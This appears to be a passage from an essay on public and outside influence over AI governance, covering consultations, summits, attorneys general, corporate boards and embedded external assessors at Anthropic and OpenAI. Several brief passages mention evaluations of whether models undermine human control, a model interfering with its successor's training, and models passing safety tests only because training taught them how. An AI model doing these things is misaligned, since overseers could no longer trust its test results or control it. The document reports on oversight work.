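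In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted everyone who commented publicly in three national consultations and looked for evidence that the governments had used the responses. In early 2024, the United States asked for comments on AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It received 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals, although the notice contained nine main questions and 52 further ones. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its AI roadmap and got 73 responses, more than half from academics. Six days after the deadline, it published a final version with the same structure as the draft. Australia allowed two months for comments, held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, and received 510 submissions.

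Aaronson and Moreno rate none of the three governments as "responsive". Australia came closest, publishing a report that explained what people had said and what it would do. It also created a temporary expert group, partly in response to requests for specialist oversight. Colombia's science ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant contributions in the final roadmap, but did not identify the changes.

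The American case is less clear than Aaronson and Moreno's verdict suggests. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the government's report recommended monitoring such models without restricting them for now. Many commenters therefore got the policy they had asked for, though they may not have caused it, since technology companies and researchers had also argued for it. Aaronson and Moreno have shown that the government failed to explain how it used the comments, but not that officials ignored them. They also complain that less than 1% of each population took part. In the United States 1% would be more than three million people, and no agency could give that many a considered reply.

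### From Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023 Britain held the first of the international AI summits at Bletchley Park, inviting a small group of governments, AI companies and a smaller number of academics and campaigners. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity in an open letter, because the organisers had left out the workers and communities whom AI was already affecting. Critics who feared extinction had less reason to object, because governments at the summit backed an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio.

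Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not control. The companies would set their own limits on acceptable risk.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was far more open. Its organisers consulted more than 10,000 people online beforehand and gave much more of the programme to jobs, culture and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. This time it was Amodei who called the summit a missed opportunity, because he thought it had paid too little attention to the dangers of powerful AI. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country, with a large public exhibition alongside the official meetings. Switzerland plans to host another in Geneva in 2027.

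As the guest lists grew, discussion at the summits focused less on extreme risk. The hosts wanted to promote AI, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris, so the new guests should not be blamed for this shift. Wider access also gave them little power, because none of the summit declarations is legally binding.

The United Nations created a more formal body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through a General Assembly resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General chose his nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, arguing that the UN should not govern AI.

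These rules prevent a few American companies or universities from dominating the panel, and they give researchers from poorer countries a better chance to take part than the early summits did. But the members have to be experts, so nobody gets a seat simply for being affected by AI. The yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

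### Local decisions about data centres

People who were unlikely to be invited to Bletchley can still go to a local planning meeting, and local governments often have to approve the enormous data centres that AI companies need. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex land for a data centre that residents feared would use too much water and electricity. The developer continued with the project outside the city limits but made a concession to the residents by changing the cooling system to use much less water.

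Courts can help either side. That same month a judge in Virginia cancelled a county's approval of a huge group of data centres near a Civil War battlefield because officials had not advertised the public hearing properly. As in the ice-minus case, opponents won on procedure without having to prove the project would do harm. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board rejected a data centre in September 2025 and the developer sued. The small township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead, partly because it could not easily afford to fight the case.

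Local officials can deal with noise, water use, air pollution and the loss of farmland, and state regulators can deal with electricity bills. Both have much less power over what an AI model does. In 1976 the councillors of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could use public health law because the organism they feared would have been inside a laboratory in their city. A chatbot trained in Arizona can give bad advice to someone in Maine, and neither place can use planning law to prevent it.

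Opponents could still slow AI as a whole if enough places refused data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new ones in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Without a national rule, a developer that loses in one town can try another, as the Genetics Institute did when it left Somerville.

### State attorneys general

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can act on harms that a planning board cannot. Attorneys general can sue on behalf of their state's residents without having to show a personal injury, so they seldom face the problem of legal standing that defeated the Sierra Club. Most are elected, which gives them a reason to listen to complaints from people with no technical knowledge.

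In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. A company has to answer a lawsuit, and the states can demand internal documents that no Senate witness had to produce.

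Lawsuits like these are better suited to harms that have already happened to identifiable people, or to promises a company has broken. A court would find it much harder to act on a prediction that some future system will escape human control.

Attorneys general have also influenced OpenAI's approach to future risks through their power to supervise charities. OpenAI began as a charity, which put it under the supervision of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended its non-profit parent's control of the business. Former employees, law professors, Geoffrey Hinton and a coalition of Californian charities asked the two attorneys general to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, and gave its discussions with the attorneys general as one reason. That October the attorneys general allowed a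 revised plan, on conditions including that a safety committee of the non-profit keep the power to halt a model's release.

This is the clearest case of outside critics of AI winning a change that bears on catastrophic risk, though they did not get everything they wanted and the committee may never use its power. Other critics would struggle to repeat it, because the two attorneys general's power over OpenAI came from the company's unusual history. They have no similar power over a company that has always been an ordinary business.

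### Why officials turn to developers

Officials have good reasons to consult the companies first. A public consultation can take months, and the companies may have released new models by the time officials have read the responses. The companies also know things that nobody else does, including what their unreleased models can do. Some of that information should stay secret and not be discussed at a public hearing, such as how a model helped someone find a flaw in a power station's software.

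*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that an industry is more likely to capture its regulators when technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI. Officials who depend on a company to explain a risk will find it hard to notice when the explanation favors the company.

Officials have used the need for secrecy to justify closing more discussions than it warrants. Dangerous capabilities may need to be discussed in private, but the Insight Forums on jobs and copyright were also closed, even though the guests mostly argued about matters they had already discussed in public.

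Governments, especially state governments, do lack expertise, but people outside the large companies have some of what officials need. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* quotes Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who suspected that the first forum had so few academics and advocates because many in government "falsely assume those groups are less familiar with the tech". The later forums support her view. At the seventh, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged the companies' claim that they could not train their models without huge amounts of other people's work, saying that they just did not know how. She may be wrong, since the leading models have all needed huge amounts of data, but senators who had heard only from the companies would not have known that the claim could be disputed.

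Governments can also hire their own experts. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, and recruited researchers from leading laboratories to test new models, sometimes before release. Its staff can check some of what companies tell ministers without publishing anything dangerous, but they still depend on the companies for voluntary access. The institute was designed to supply technical advice, so it gives unions and worried parents no say over what it tests.

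## Who is heard inside AI companies

Governments that want to test an AI model usually need its maker's permission. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. American rules reserve seats for outsiders on the committees that review genetic engineering and research on people, but they reserve none inside AI companies. The companies mostly decide which outsiders to let in, what to show them and what they can publish.

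### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 three outside directors of OpenAI had, on paper, more power over a leading AI company than any other outsiders. A non-profit board controlled the business, investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of building advanced AI that benefits humanity. The three were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The other three directors worked at OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. That autumn Altman complained about a paper Toner co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot.

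On 17 November 2023 the three outsiders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Sutskever changed sides, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

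Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down, that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check it against Toner's account.

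The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they depended on him for information and on his staff to keep the company running. They might have kept more support if they had explained their decision, but the employees would still have had a financial interest in his return.

Two state attorneys general allowed the 2025 restructuring on conditions. It left the non-profit with about a quarter of the business and the right to appoint the business's directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which kept its power to halt a release. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used this power, because its proceedings are confidential.

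### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave some power over its board to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose design it published in September 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company. The number of directors they elect rises from one to a majority over several years. The first five trustees included the heads of the RAND Corporation and two global health and development charities. Only one, Paul Christiano, was an AI researcher. By early 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge.

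The trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. They get advance notice of some important decisions, but the published design does not require them to tell the public what they learn. To stop a model's release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

The trustees have mostly chosen business executives as directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. Executives know how to supervise a large company, but patients' groups, unions and other critics of AI have no more claim on these seats than at an ordinary business.

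Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This provision matters more since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Some new shareholders may care more about the share price than the trust, and might object if the directors made an expensive decision for safety's sake.

### Assessors move in

The outsiders who see the most of an AI company's work are technical specialists the company has invited. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms that were usual until recently. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they wanted to publish. It offered to pay them, but never made payment depend on the results.

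Testers could get a substantive response under these terms. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI estimated how dangerous they might become if someone retrained them for biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside specialists to review the method and changed it in response. It also published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

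But outside testers often saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use new models internally long before they sell them, and a model could do harm during that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company watches its models, which testers cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do more of this work itself.

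In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The first team came from METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

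Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that assessors need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Assessors are supposed to see this material and tell the public what they conclude.

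Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a company, that METR has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants.

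METR's record partly answers the charge about independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its expectations about future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so METR may or may not have influenced the decision.

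Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its objections.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise in September 2026. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors because nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but says they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

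Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him on this point. The non-profit research lab writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' reasoning. They will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve each assessor and any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment apart from computing costs, equipment and office space.

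Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal, which excludes some of the models that most need outside scrutiny, because nobody else can test them. Transluce cannot stop a release, but the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can. The committee will get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

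Apollo Research has somewhat different terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether the company's models try to undermine human control. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee tells Apollo about a worry that no document records, the public might therefore never learn of it.

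In the other two assessments, METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work sounds more like contract work than outside assessment, and he has a good point, since Goodfire will report mainly to the people it is assessing.

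### Redactions and a refusal to Parliament

Amodei had said that assessors should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless sought significant control over publication in private negotiations, because they feared that assessors would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. The safeguards discussed included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by its newer evaluators.

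The fear is reasonable, since an assessor who has seen how one company trains its models would be valuable to another. But the same facts may be both trade secrets and evidence of danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

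Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

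Byrne's request is difficult to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because a confidential copy need not reach any competitor. Committees can leak, and members would need help assessing the evidence, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations, but Parliament can hire advisers. So far, six METR employees have seen evidence about a risk to the British public that elected representatives have not seen.

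*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a further reason to publish more. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A model may do well on a company's safety tests only because its training taught it how to pass them. Readers who see only an assessor's conclusion therefore have to trust the assessor's judgment, and other researchers can't use the unpublished evidence to develop better standards.

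Some secrecy protects the public. A method that makes AI improve faster could be dangerous if a careless competitor had it, and critics who want development to slow down should not want every laboratory to have it. But the company also has a commercial interest in the same secrecy, so it should not decide alone what to remove.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to have outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report that day. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

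The accord extends outside review to companies that had promised less than Anthropic, but it is voluntary and the companies themselves hire the auditors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessors may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

Almost all these assessors are specialists in AI or its misuse, and their assignments do not include judging how much danger other people should accept. A teacher or translator who objects to what AI is doing to their work would have no reason to expect an assessor reviewing a training run to hear their objection.

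### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

AI companies have occasionally asked ordinary people for advice. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model uses to criticise and improve its own answers. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write one. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

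Participants proposed rules on a website called Polis and voted on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept rules that had wide support in both. This excluded contentious rules, such as one that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

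The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test, especially about disability and physical appearance. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution, but when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from the experiment. The change was small, but citizens' panels on nanotechnology seldom had a comparable traceable effect.

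In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting the public. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the document on some points where they differed. It rejected other suggestions, including one about political material tailored to particular audiences, and gave its reasons.

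This was a better answer than most people get when they send comments to a government. But both companies chose the participants and the subject, and kept the final decision. They asked what a chatbot should say, not whether to build a more powerful one or how much risk to take with it. Participants did not see confidential evidence and had no way to stop a release.

### AI agents that speak for people

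Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have tried using AI to gather public views on a larger scale (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Each of their AI agents interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

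In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent represent them in one, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their satisfaction on a ten-point scale averaged 7.6 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated being represented by an agent about as fair as taking part directly. But the budgets were hypothetical. One participant still felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people might be less satisfied if an agent lost an argument over their own street or job.

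Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, to find out what gave an agent influence. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their side's preference when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they spoke later, or when they were based on Anthropic's Claude. If a company made real decisions this way, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might have more influence. In the survey, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

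An agent that represents a real person has some claim to standing, because it can work like the solicitors whom Collins and Evans accept in the political part of a decision. But a client can ask a solicitor what happened and dismiss one who argues badly. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss information that companies cannot share with the public. The people they represented could not then check what the agents had said for them, or change their own minds in response to the evidence.

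A simulated person has no such claim, because no one is there to be harmed by being ignored or to receive a reply. Simulated people can still help a company anticipate objections, but in an early test they agreed with suspicious ease. All 1,000 of their discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents ended at the first opportunity. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend what real people can contribute, not to replace them.

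### Employees who warn the public

Employees have information that outside critics lack, but companies can punish them for sharing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take away their shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known that the company had threatened to do so.

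In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect employees who went public after other methods had failed. The signers accepted that companies had trade secrets to protect. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was important and replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline run by the company does not help much when the complaint is about the people in charge.

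The signers also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worries them about AI is legal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents when they tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the employee what they are doing about the report. An engineer with other duties who notices a danger has less protection, and the law does not give anyone the power to halt a project.

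### Subpoenas and a statement against Anthropic

Campaigning groups can see only the company information that the company publishes or its employees leak. In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to seek information from at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. It sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over its plan to become a more conventional business.

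One was Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home during dinner, and that it demanded his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

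It is fair to ask a group that has joined a lawsuit who pays for its work. Messages about a state bill on catastrophic risk are much harder to connect with Musk's complaint. A subpoena also burdens a small charity far more than it burdens OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said his subpoena had made insurers unwilling to cover the group. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that what his company was doing "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

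On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers agreed less about what Anthropic should do, since some wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up.

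The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had defended the decision to *Time* magazine, saying that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone loses its influence over the others. But if every company used the same argument, none of them would ever stop.

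The share listing went ahead the next day. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He had been calling for companies to slow down together since September, so the delay is only weak evidence that the statement had any effect.
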